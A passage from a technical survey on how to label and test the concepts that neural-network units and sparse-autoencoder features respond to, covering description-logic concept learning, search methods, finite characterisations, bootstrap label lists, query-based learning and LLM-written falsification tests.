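| Premier League | 0.97 (2) | 1.00 (5) | 0.47 (298) | 1.00 (23) |
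| Pyrimidine | 0.95 (6) | 0.91 (6) | 0.82 (16) | 0.90 (61) |

On the hepatitis data, the best-fit concept had more than 53,000 symbols and the lowest score, although no concept in the language fits the training examples better. Bounded fitting and EvoLearner both found short concepts, and the differences between them were mostly smaller than the variation from one test to the next. None of the programs did well on Carcinogenesis, where a concept true of everything scores 0.71. TDL was at a disadvantage because it can't use numerical features.

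Bounded fitting did better on tasks that required an exact fit. On 120 tasks that require counting, it found more accurate concepts than both EvoLearner and TDL within five minutes. In the 2025 experiments, which used plain ALC, it found an exact fit for all 45 tasks about family relations. A rival program, SParCEL, was often faster but failed on five of them.

Bounded fitting can lose its guarantee when labels mention exact numbers, but the 2026 paper proves that the guarantee still holds if each feature has a limited number of possible values or each thing is related to a limited number of others. Photographs with at most 50 annotated objects, for example, would meet the second condition.

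### The search programs used on networks

#### Refinement in DL-Learner

DL-Learner starts with the concept "anything" and makes it more specific step by step, a process called *refinement*. For the street unit, it might go from "anything" to "contains something", then "contains a road", then "contains a road and a car". If a perfect fit is required, it can abandon any concept that misses a positive example, because further refinement can't bring that example back. It uses heuristics to choose which concept to refine next.

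Whether refinement comes with a generalization guarantee can depend on which steps it allows. Ten Cate and colleagues compared two simple versions for EL, both of which explore all the refinements at one step before moving to the next. In the first, a step can lead to any more specific concept up to about twice the current size. This version is an Occam algorithm, so it has the guarantee. In the second, a step can lead only to a more specific concept with no other concept in between. This version finds the most general fit, so it has no such guarantee. It isn't known whether DL-Learner has the guarantee, because the heuristics it uses are too complicated for either proof to apply.

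The researchers also compared DL-Learner's program for EL, called ELTL, with their own bounded-fitting program, SPELL. On questions about films and famous people, SPELL was roughly 30 times faster. On six tasks with a more complex ontology about universities, it took less than a second each time, while ELTL took between 28 seconds and 10 minutes on four tasks and didn't finish the other two within an hour. But some concepts suit refinement better:

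| Target concept | ELTL | SPELL |
|---|---|---|
| a chain of 16 relations | 1 second | 68 seconds |
| a chain of 18 relations | 1 second | over 10 minutes |
| a related object with 8 properties | 20 seconds | under 1 second |
| a related object with 10 properties | over 10 minutes | under 1 second |

Refinement can reach a chain of k relations in k minimal steps, but it needs 2ᵏ to reach a related object with k properties. SPELL has more trouble with long chains because each relation enlarges the expression it must find. Labels for photographs are more likely to list an object's properties than to follow a chain of 18 relations, which favours SPELL's method, bounded fitting.

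ELTL generalized about as well as SPELL, although it has no proven guarantee. Its median accuracy on new examples rose from 77% with five training examples to 96% with 40 and 98% with 60. Ten Cate and colleagues suggest that its heuristics favour small concepts, which might make it an Occam algorithm.

#### Fewer calls to the reasoner in ECII

To test a candidate concept, DL-Learner has to run a reasoning program to find which examples the concept covers, and each run can be slow with a large ontology. ECII, which Sarker and Hitzler introduced in 2019, runs the reasoner far less often. It uses the reasoner to get the necessary facts about the examples, then scores combinations of classes without it. This makes ECII fast enough for the two million classes that Dalal and colleagues used.

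But ECII explores only part of the language, so it may miss a concept that fits and return an approximation. Its coverage score measures how well the returned concept matches the examples, not whether a better one exists. No one has proved that ECII returns the best concept or that the concepts it returns generalize.

#### Beam search for logical combinations

Mu and Andreas build formulas one concept at a time using *beam search*. The number of formulas the search keeps at each step is the *beam size*.

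The method can miss a combination whose parts score poorly on their own. Suppose a unit is active at ten positions, all on red cars. "Red" and "car" each hold at 1,000 positions, including those ten, so each has an IoU of 0.01. Five other concepts each hold at one of the active positions and 41 inactive ones, for an IoU of about 0.02. With a beam size of five, the search keeps those five and drops "red" and "car". If formulas can have only two concepts, the search never tries "red and car", which would score 1 if there are no other red cars. None of the formulas it does try can score above 0.1.

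### How far beam search falls short

Until recently, nobody knew how often this happens on real units, because there were too many formulas to check. With 1,198 concepts, three connectives and up to three concepts per formula, there are about 15 billion ways to write one. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin found a way to identify the best formula without scoring them all.

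For each partial formula, the algorithm calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach and a lower limit on the IoU of the best extension. It can discard a partial formula whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit found so far. Since the upper limits are never too low, it can't discard the best formula.

The limits are easier to calculate at positions with only one annotation. If a position is annotated "car" and nothing else, "car and red" is false there, while "car or red" and "car and not red" are both true. The algorithm can count such positions exactly and has to estimate only where annotations overlap. For units in ResNet-18, it estimated limits for about 128 million formulas and then needed to score only 47 exactly, on average. This took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search, while a beam search guided by the same kind of estimate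 took two minutes.

La Rosa and Gilpin then compared the best formulas with those from a beam search of size five, using annotations that often overlap.

| Network | Formulas that differ from the best one | Average IoU where they differ: beam search | Average IoU where they differ: best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

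Some of these differences are ties, in which the same concepts are connected differently but get the same score. Ties account for 27% of the differences in DenseNet. The rest are cases where beam search missed the highest score, which happened for about 28% of DenseNet's units.

Two formulas can tie in score and still mean different things. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search returned "ball pit OR (flower AND NOT dining room)". The first formula implies that a ball pit in a dining room wouldn't activate the unit, but nothing supports that claim because no image in the collection shows a ball pit in a dining room.

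The improvements in score are small. For the ResNet units where the two methods differed, finding the best formula raised the average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077. A better search cannot raise these scores much further unless the concept language, the annotations or the choice of activations also changes.

The algorithm's result is optimal only among formulas that add up to three different concepts one at a time, which excludes a formula such as "(red and car) or (blue and bicycle)". The algorithm slows down for units that match nothing well, and for data in which nearly every position has several annotations, as in the sentence data that Mu and Andreas used.

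## When examples single out one concept and when rivals remain

Even a search that checks every formula can end in a tie, as it did between the two formulas about ball pits and flowers. A concept that alone has the highest score may still have rivals that score almost as well but behave differently on inputs nobody sampled. If two concepts differ on one input in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the inputs that separate them. If the source contains no such inputs, no sample of any size from it will separate the two concepts. A label can meet the PAC standard at ε = 0.05 without anyone looking for inputs that separate it from its rivals.

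### Examples that leave only one concept

A *finite characterisation* of a concept is a finite set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other in the language. Learning theorists also call it a *teaching set*, because a student who knows the language could work out the concept from it. Ten Cate and Dalmau (2021) point out in *Conjunctive Queries* that a learner can be certain of its answer only once the examples it has seen form such a set.

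Ten Cate and colleagues illustrate this with three vehicles. The target concept is an e-bike, meaning a bicycle that contains a battery.

- soltera2 (positive) is a bicycle that contains a battery.
- px10 (negative) is a bicycle that contains a basket.
- teslaY (negative) is a car that contains a battery.

Only six EL concepts are true of soltera2. Each may or may not require a bicycle, and it may require a battery inside, something inside, or nothing in particular (2 × 3 = 6). The four that don't mention a battery are also true of px10, and "contains a battery" is also true of teslaY. That leaves "a bicycle that contains a battery".

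ALC can also describe soltera2 by what it lacks, so "a bicycle that contains no basket" fits too. We could exclude that rival by adding a negative example, a bicycle with neither a basket nor a battery. But "a bicycle that contains a battery and no basket" would still fit.

The EL example follows a general pattern. The positive example has exactly what the concept requires, which excludes concepts that require more. Each negative example narrowly fails to meet the requirements in a different way, which excludes concepts that require less. The negative examples are built from slightly weaker concepts, which logicians call the *frontier* of the target. Ten Cate and Dalmau found a polynomial-time method for computing frontiers that works for EL, even with reversed relations.

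For lists of required objects, the recipe needs very few images. Three are enough for "road and car": a positive image with only a road and a car, a negative image with only a road, and a negative image with only a car. A random sample needed 171 photographs for a much weaker guarantee. But whoever chooses the three images must first know or guess the concept.

The number of images needed grows quickly as the language gains connectives. *Modal Fragments* (Bezhanishvili, ten Cate and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results for languages without relations. With eight kinds of object and only "and", nine images are always enough. If the language adds "or", the three images no longer single out "a road and a car", because "a road and a car, or a bicycle" also fits. We can single out the original concept with different negatives, one image with every object except a road and another with every object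 except a car. Other concepts need far more images, such as "at least four of the eight objects", which needs 126. If the language also adds "not", every concept needs all 256 kinds of image, because for any kind left out, there is another concept that differs only on that kind.

Adding a word to the vocabulary can also destroy uniqueness. Ten Cate and colleagues give an example in a language with "some", "and" and "or", where the target is, in everyday terms, "admires an artist".

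- The positive example is a non-artist who admires an artist, who admires nobody.
- The negative example is an artist who admires a non-artist, who admires an artist who admires herself.

The odd chain in the negative example excludes rivals such as "is an artist or admires one" and "admires an artist, or admires someone who does". If "artist" and "admires" are the only words available, just one concept fits. If the word "baker" is also available and nobody in the examples is a baker, "admires an artist or a baker" fits too. If instead the artist in the positive example is the only baker, "admires an artist who is also a baker" fits.

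### Which description logics allow it

Ten Cate and colleagues then asked which description logics give every concept a finite characterisation when the vocabulary is fixed. Every language in the table has "some" and "and". The symbol ⊥ means "nothing", and counting refers to expressions such as "at least three".

| What else the language has | Finite characterisation for every concept? | Difficulty |
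|---|---|---|
| ⊤, ⊥ and reversed relations | yes | polynomial time |
| ⊤, ⊥, reversed relations and "or" | yes | some concepts need exponentially large sets |
| "all", counting and ⊤ | yes | some concepts need exponentially large sets, perhaps much larger |
| "all" and "or" | yes | the sets can outgrow any fixed tower of exponentials |
| "all", with either ⊥ or reversed relations | no | |
| "all", "or" and ⊤ | no | |
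| counting, with either "or" or ⊥ | no | |
| "not", as in ALC | no | |
| counting and reversed relations, with or without ⊤ | unknown | |

EL belongs in the top row. Unless P = NP, only languages within that row have a polynomial-time method for constructing the examples.

An ontology can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose the class names are Animal, Cat, Dog and Red, and the language has "and", "or" and "not". Without background knowledge, singling out "red cat" requires an example of each of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If an ontology states that cats and dogs are animals and that nothing is both a cat and a dog, only eight combinations are possible, so eight examples are enough. Without the ontology, "a red cat that is not a dog" would also fit those eight, and excluding it would require a red example that is both a cat and a dog.

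However, an ontology can also make a finite characterisation impossible. Ten Cate and colleagues studied *DL-Lite*, a simple ontology language that can express class hierarchies like the one Dalal and colleagues used. EL keeps its finite characterisations under every DL-Lite ontology, even with ⊥ added. A program can construct the examples in polynomial time for any concept that the ontology allows to have members. With reversed relations, "all" or counting added, EL no longer has finite characterisations under every DL-Lite ontology. Whether it still does with "or" added is unknown.

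Reversed relations cause trouble when the ontology forces loops. If every person has a parent and every parent is a person, any finite example that contains a person must contain someone who is their own ancestor. With reversed relations, no finite set of such examples is enough to single out every concept.

### Why richer languages leave rivals

One of the proofs shows why adding connectives prevents a finite set of examples from singling out one concept. Suppose a language has counting and "or", and some finite set of images singles out "contains a crosswalk". If the most cars in any of those images is 50, then "contains a crosswalk, or at least 51 cars" also fits the whole set. It is a different concept, though, because it includes a picture of a car park with 51 cars and no crosswalk. Adding that picture to the set would exclude this rival, but raising the number of cars would produce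 another.

Text has the same problem, because a text can always be longer. If no excerpt is longer than 1,000 words, none can distinguish "mentions a road at some point" from "mentions a road in the first 1,000 words". *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) studies linear temporal logic, which describes sequences using phrases such as "at some point" and "at the next step". For finite sequences, it finds only six maximal versions of the logic in which every concept has a finite characterisation, and all six are quite limited in what they can express.

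Allowing patterns as examples, such as "any number of words with no road, then a road", restores uniqueness for one richer version. Each pattern stands for infinitely many texts, and nobody can run a network on all of them, so patterns are more useful for explaining a formula to another person than for investigating a unit.

English can express all these rivals, so no finite set of excerpts fits only one English description. One description can also fit many different features. An investigator who settles on "mentions a road" is relying partly on the examples and partly on a preference for simple descriptions. That preference is usually sensible, but the simplest description that fits the examples may still be wrong. For example, neuron 106 in Mu and Andreas's study responded to sports fields other than football fields, and a preference for simplicity would remove the football exception.

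### When the best label leads by a small margin

Investigators rarely have a finite characterisation, so they usually choose the concept with the highest score on a random sample. Whether this finds the right concept depends on how far ahead it is. Yan and colleagues assume that the right concept is in the language and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by at least Δ. If sampling error moves each score by less than Δ/2, the right concept still comes first. For accuracy, this happens with probability at least 1 − p if the number of inputs m satisfies

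m ≥ 2 ln(2|C|/p) / Δ².

This is the agnostic bound with Δ in place of ε. The investigator chooses ε, but the unit and the concept language determine Δ, whose value the investigator doesn't know. For a list of 20,000 words and p = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,700 inputs if Δ is 0.1, 272,000 if Δ is 0.01, and 27 million if Δ is 0.001.

These figures are too high for near-synonyms, because only the few inputs on which the two labels disagree help to choose between them. Suppose two labels disagree on 1% of inputs, and the better one matches the unit on 60% of those. Then Δ is only 0.002, and the formula gives about two million inputs even if these are the only two candidates. But with about 65 disagreements, the better label will match the unit more often than the other 95% of the time, and a random sample of 6,500 inputs would contain about that many. If two words apply to exactly the same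 images, as "cab" and "taxi" do, Δ is zero and no number of inputs can separate them.

### Lists of likely labels

Instead of a single label, an investigator can report a short list that probably includes the right one. Yan and colleagues build such a list using the *bootstrap*, a standard statistical technique that imitates new samples by reusing an old one:

1. Make 100 new probing sets, each the same size as the original, by drawing inputs from it at random with replacement. Some inputs then appear several times and others not at all.
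2. Run the labelling method on each new set and count how often it returns each concept.
3. Add concepts to the list, starting with the most frequent, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

This takes little extra compute, because the network has to process each input only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added about 30% to the total time. The researchers compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on neurons from three image classifiers.

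| Network | Method | Runs that return the most frequent concept, average | Concepts needed to cover 90% of runs, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |

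On ResNet-50, a third of CLIP-Dissect's runs and a fifth of Network Dissection's returned an answer other than the most frequent one, even though all the images came from the same collection. CLIP-Dissect also tended to return more abstract concepts, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". A stable label can still be wrong, since a method that returned "crosswalk" for every unit would be perfectly stable.

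Yan and colleagues also give a theorem about how likely the list is to include the right concept. Suppose each run returns the right concept with probability at least 1 − p. If the list accounts for 95 runs and leaves out the right concept, at most five runs can have returned it. If the runs are independent, this is very unlikely. Even when p is 0.9, it happens less than 6% of the time. (The paper prints the formula in two versions that swap p and 1 − p, so this figure comes directly from the argument.)

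The proof assumes that each run uses a fresh probing set drawn independently from the original source, but the resamples all come from one probing set and share whatever is unusual about it. Suppose the right concept and a rival disagree on only three images in that set, and the rival matches the unit on all three. About 5% of resamples contain none of the three images, and the rival wins in all the others. The list may then contain only the rival. If the right concept generally matches the unit on 60% of such images, the chance that the rival matches on all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Taking 10,000 resamples instead of 100 would not reduce this risk, but collecting fresh probing sets would. The lists are still a useful measure of how much a label depends on the sample, but the theorem doesn't establish how often they include the right concept.

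Statisticians have met similar problems when ranking hospitals, universities and genes. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) shows that when ranks are very uncertain, the standard bootstrap estimates the size of the uncertainty only roughly. Smaller resamples can correct this, but the analyst has to choose their size. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) instead tests whether each candidate could be the best and keeps all those that pass. This method allows ties, so it doesn't need a margin Δ. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) constructs sets that also allow candidates with highly correlated scores, which near-synonyms are likely to have.

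### Many explanations of one small network

Knowing how a network responds to every input doesn't settle how it computes those responses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough for a program to list the possible explanations. Their main example has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and two layers of three neurons. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several combinations of simpler steps give this result, including "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)".

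They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that produce the right output when everything else is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, which again depends on a cut-off. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if the cut-off is 0.3 and "and" if it is 0.7. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

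They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

Among networks with at least one valid explanation, as the width of each hidden layer increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network to compute up to four logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but didn't make them unique. In a larger network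 that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always single out one circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two parts of a network, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is "A or B". Either part alone produces the right output, so the two smallest circuits tie. Changing one part at a time rules out both. If the input is 1 and we force A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Forcing B to 0 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way. Only the circuit with both parts always gives the same result as the network.

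There is evidence of the same ambiguity in real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits that did the same job in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the same computation can be described in more or less detail, so some of the variety also depends on the level of detail researchers choose.

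### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict or control what the network does. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two mathematical formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They also mention a dispute about experiments that may activate pathways a network doesn't normally use. Critics argued that the resulting explanations misrepresent how the network works, and defenders answered that the explanations still let us predict and control its behaviour.

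This reply is convincing when the rivals don't differ in anything we want to know. All 85 XOR circuits give the right output for every input, so any of them will do if we only need the output. But they differ in which neurons matter, so we can't choose one arbitrarily if we plan to remove a neuron.

Rival labels for a unit usually lead to different predictions on some inputs. A doctor who uses the pneumonia detector only at the original hospital may get good predictions from either "lung opacity" or "hospital markings". At a second hospital the predictions can differ, and the doctor needs X-rays that show only one of the two features to find out which label is right.

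## Testing rival concepts with purpose-made inputs

The doctor in the pneumonia example needs X-rays that show lung opacity or hospital markings but not both. An investigator who can run the network may be able to make such distinguishing images instead of waiting to find them. Five concepts still fit the street photographs. If one of them is right, three edited copies of image 1 are enough to identify it: one without the crosswalk, one without the road and one without the car. If the unit still fires without the crosswalk, only "road and car" is left. If it stops, the other two copies show whether the road and the car also matter.

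### Learning by asking

Angluin's 1988 paper describes a learner that chooses its own questions. It can ask whether a single input belongs to the target concept (a *membership query*) or whether a proposed concept matches the target (an *equivalence query*). If the proposed concept is wrong, the reply is a *counterexample*, an input that the proposed concept misclassifies.

Running the network on a new input answers a membership query about a unit. Nobody can answer an equivalence query, but random tests can stand in for it. To test its i-th proposal, the learner draws

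mᵢ = (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2) / ε

random inputs. If the unit and the proposal disagree on one of them, that input is the counterexample. If they agree on all of them, the learner stops and returns the proposal. A proposal with an error above ε passes its test with probability at most δ/2ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. At ε = δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 74 random inputs and the tenth needs 199. The learner then has a PAC guarantee instead of certainty.

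Random tests work badly for units that rarely fire. If a unit fires on one input in a thousand, the proposal that it never fires has a 93% chance of passing the first test. Investigators therefore also search for counterexamples deliberately. A search can find rare failures that random tests would miss, but finding none does not by itself guarantee anything about the proposal's accuracy.

### Removing one object at a time

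Suppose a unit responds to some list of required objects and fires on a photograph that contains twelve objects. We can find the list as follows:

1. Remove one object and run the network.
2. If the unit stops firing, the object is required, so put it back.
3. If the unit still fires, the object isn't required, so leave it out.
4. Repeat with the next object until all twelve have had a turn.

After twelve queries, only the required objects remain. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because 2¹² = 4,096 lists of required objects fit the original photograph and each yes-or-no answer may eliminate only half of those that remain. Learning the list would take 227 random photographs at ε = δ = 0.05, even if those twelve were the only kinds of object, and the list could still be wrong on 5% of inputs. The starting photograph can be one of those that activate the unit most strongly, since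 it doesn't have to be random.

If only a few objects matter, removing many at once finds them faster. Suppose a unit fires on a 1,000-word text and requires only two of the words. We can find both in about two dozen queries by removing large blocks of words and halving any block that matters.

#### Concepts that contain "or"

Suppose the unit fires on either a crosswalk or both a road and a car, and the photograph contains all three. If we remove the crosswalk first, the unit keeps firing because of the road and the car, and the procedure ends with "road and car". If we remove the road first, the procedure ends with "crosswalk". Each answer gives a sufficient condition for the unit to fire, but neither is the whole concept.

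Equivalence queries solve this problem. If we propose "road and car", a possible counterexample is a picture of an empty crosswalk. Repeating the removal procedure on that picture gives "crosswalk", and we join the two answers with "or". For a concept made of k such alternatives, without "not", this takes at most k + 1 equivalence queries and one round of removals for each alternative. When random tests replace the equivalence queries, the procedure may stop before it finds every alternative. If 1% of pictures show a crosswalk but lack a road, a car or both, there is a 48% chance that 74 random pictures include no such picture.

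Concepts with "or" can be infeasible to learn from membership queries alone. *Exact Learning of Lightweight Description Logic Ontologies* (Konev, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) shows why with an argument of Angluin's, which we can adapt to pictures. Suppose there are 40 kinds of object, in 20 pairs. The unit fires whenever both members of any pair are present. It also fires on one secret combination of exactly one object from each pair.

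A picture with a complete pair always activates the unit, whatever the secret combination is. A picture that has no complete pair and is missing both members of some pair never activates it. We can therefore learn about the combination only from pictures with exactly one object from each pair, and each such picture that doesn't activate the unit rules out just one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. In the worst case, we need 1,048,575 queries.

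#### Concepts that contain "not"

If the unit responds to "a road and no bicycle", no photograph that activates it contains a bicycle, so removing objects can't reveal that bicycles matter. The procedure returns "road", with no sign that the answer is incomplete. To discover the exception, we have to add objects as well as remove them. This takes one query for each kind of object, so eight kinds require eight queries, and two million classes could require two million.

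### What description logics allow

Ten Cate and Dalmau proved that membership queries alone are enough to learn any EL concept in polynomial time, even with reversed relations, if there is no ontology. Their method extends the removal procedure to descriptions with relations. The learner starts with a description that requires too much and makes examples from slightly weaker versions of it. If one example still belongs to the target, the learner switches to that weaker version and repeats the process. When none does, the current description is the target.

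Background knowledge makes the task harder. Funk, Jung and Lutz (2021) showed in *Actively Learning Concepts and Conjunctive Queries under ELr-Ontologies* that with an EL ontology, a learner can still identify EL concepts in polynomial time if it uses both membership and equivalence queries. Membership queries alone aren't enough, and equivalence queries alone aren't enough unless P = NP. If the ontology also uses reversed relations, a polynomial number of queries isn't always enough, even with both kinds. Frazier and Pitt showed that learning concepts in CLASSIC also requires both.

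A learner that uses only membership queries can't be certain of its answer unless the target has a finite characterisation, so membership queries alone aren't enough for ALC. If every concept in a language has a finite characterisation and a program can construct it, a learner can go through the concepts in order, test the unit on each one's characterisation, and stop when every answer matches. But the number of queries can be astronomical. Constructing a characterisation starts from a known concept, whereas a learner has to find the concept, so even a fast construction method doesn't guarantee a fast learner, as Ten Cate and colleagues point out.

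### Counterexamples from inside a network

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, an early application to neural networks, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used the network's internal state to build a substitute for equivalence queries. They studied recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers after each symbol. They wanted to describe each network's yes-or-no output with a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads. Angluin had shown in 1987 that a learner can identify finite automata in polynomial time using membership and equivalence queries.

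The researchers ran the network to answer membership queries. For equivalence queries, they divided the network's possible internal states into a few regions and treated each region as one state of a second, approximate automaton. When this automaton and the learner's proposed one classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on that string. Either the proposal was wrong, and the string became a counterexample for the learner, or the regions were too coarse, and the researchers split one and tried again.

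One of their networks recognized simple email addresses and had made no mistakes on its training or test data, but the search still found strings that the network misclassified. The method doesn't prove that the final automaton is right about the network, because the two automata may agree and both be wrong.

### Generated images

*CoSy* (2024) uses an image generator to test plain-language labels for a network's units. The generator makes pictures from a unit's label, and the method compares the unit's activations on these pictures with those on ordinary photographs. The main score is the chance that a random generated picture activates the unit more strongly than a random photograph, so 0.5 means no difference.

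The researchers first tried this on output neurons, whose correct labels are the classes they predict. For 50 output neurons in each of four image classifiers, the correct labels averaged 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. The low random scores also show that these neurons were not responding to something all generated pictures have in common, because the random labels would then have scored well too.

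They then tested 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. Labels from CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.95, and labels from INVERT, a method that chooses concepts using the same kind of score, averaged 0.96. Labels from MILAN averaged 0.44. MILAN often produced labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can't easily draw, so its low score may partly reflect the generator's limitations.

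These pictures test whether the label is enough to activate the unit, but not whether it is necessary. If a unit responds to any road with a car, the narrower label "crosswalk, road and car" would get an excellent score. Even "crosswalk" might score well, because a generator prompted for a crosswalk will usually draw a road and may well add some cars. Distinguishing these labels from "road and car" would require pictures of roads and cars with no crosswalk, and pictures of crosswalks with no car.

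### Language models that write the tests

Text is easier to write for a specific test. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-5, to explain sparse-autoencoder features. GPT-5 reads ten excerpts that strongly activate a feature, proposes several explanations, and writes a test text for each. A program measures the feature's activation on the text, and GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or writes another test.

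Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature explanations, labeled one feature "English negative contractions using 'n't'". Test texts containing "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, and the revised explanation mentions only "can't". Another feature activated on locks in computer code, such as Python's RLock. The sentence "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate it, which ruled out the explanation that the feature responds to the word "lock" in general.

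The researchers compared the final explanations with Neuronpedia's on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three language models. A language model wrote new sentences from each explanation, and a sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the highest-activating original excerpt.

| Average over the 12 layers | Neuronpedia | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
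| Share of new sentences that activate the feature | 30% | 59% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual activations | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The share of successful sentences nearly doubled, but this measure favours narrow explanations, as *CoSy*'s score does. A feature that responds to all negative contractions would fire on sentences written from the narrower explanation "can't". The correlation, which also covers texts that activate the feature weakly, improved much less.

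*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of a label that is far too broad. The existing explanation of one feature was "third-person singular verbs", but sentences written to match it did not activate the feature. The feature actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

### Searching for a label's failures

Testing a label requires negative examples as well as texts that match it. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for negative sentences that closely resemble the positive ones, because these expose overly broad explanations more effectively than less similar sentences do. A tree-based search then refines the explanation over several rounds.

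A second project challenged the claim that certain features detect reasoning. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) started with the 100 features that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text in each setting (a combination of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts). Words such as "wait" and "therefore" are also more common in reasoning texts, so a feature could separate the two kinds of text without detecting reasoning.

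They tested this by inserting a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into ordinary text. In every setting, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting small increases. In the 14 settings that the paper's main tables break down, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large increase.

Some features didn't respond to inserted words. The researchers selected 248 of these and had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for failures of two kinds:

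- a text without reasoning that reached at least half the feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts
- a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the reasoning but brought the activation below a twentieth of that maximum

The model had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three of each. None of the 248 features met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not reasoning followed.

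This is good evidence that none of these features tracks reasoning exactly. It is weaker evidence about how often the label "reasoning" would be wrong, since a determined search may find six failures even for a label that is right 99% of the time. The study also had no comparison group of features with well-established labels, which would have shown how many good labels also fail within ten rounds. The researchers also note that the model might represent reasoning across many features at once, which a test of single features can't detect.

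### When the right input is hard to make

Some of the inputs that the theory requires can't exist, which is sometimes harmless. If every crosswalk lies on a road, nobody can make a picture of a crosswalk without a road, but then "crosswalk" and "crosswalk and road" cover exactly the same possible pictures. It matters more when a method needs an impossible input as an intermediate step. To find a forbidden object among two million classes quickly, we would add objects from a million of them at once and see whether the unit stops firing, but no photograph can hold that many.

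Edits can also change more than the investigator intended. Painting over a crosswalk removes its white stripes, so a unit that responds to stripes would also stop firing. A smudge left by the editing might also stop the unit from firing. To help separate these explanations, the investigator could add one picture with the crosswalk replaced by a striped awning and another with an equally large patch of plain road painted over.

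Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the right comparison depends on the feature's label. A feature that supposedly detects a point of grammar should respond the same way when the words change but the grammar doesn't, whereas a feature for a particular word need not. A language model wrote the paraphrases in the reasoning study, and they are a fair test only if they preserve the reasoning.

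The cut-off can make the removal procedure's result misleading even when the edit is perfect. Image 1 has an activation of 10.0, and the cut-off is 8.0. If removing the building lowers the activation to 7.5, the procedure records the building as required, although the unit still responds strongly without it. Recording the size of each drop, rather than only whether the activation fell below the cut-off, would reveal this.

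Finally, a unit may treat artificial inputs differently from its normal ones. In *CoSy*'s tests on output neurons, generated pictures of a class activated the neuron slightly more than photographs of the same class did. The "cross_walk" neuron that Dalal and colleagues studied may show the opposite, since most of the crosswalk pictures that failed to activate it were computer-generated. Such a failure may not count against the label if it only has to work on photographs. Likewise, a strange text that activates a "reasoning" feature may never occur in normal use. Only a sample from normal use can show how often such failures happen there.

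## Checking a label on fresh data

A random sample from normal use has another advantage. If nobody used it to find the label, the size of the concept language no longer matters. The investigator draws m new inputs, runs the network on them, and counts how often the unit and the label disagree. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

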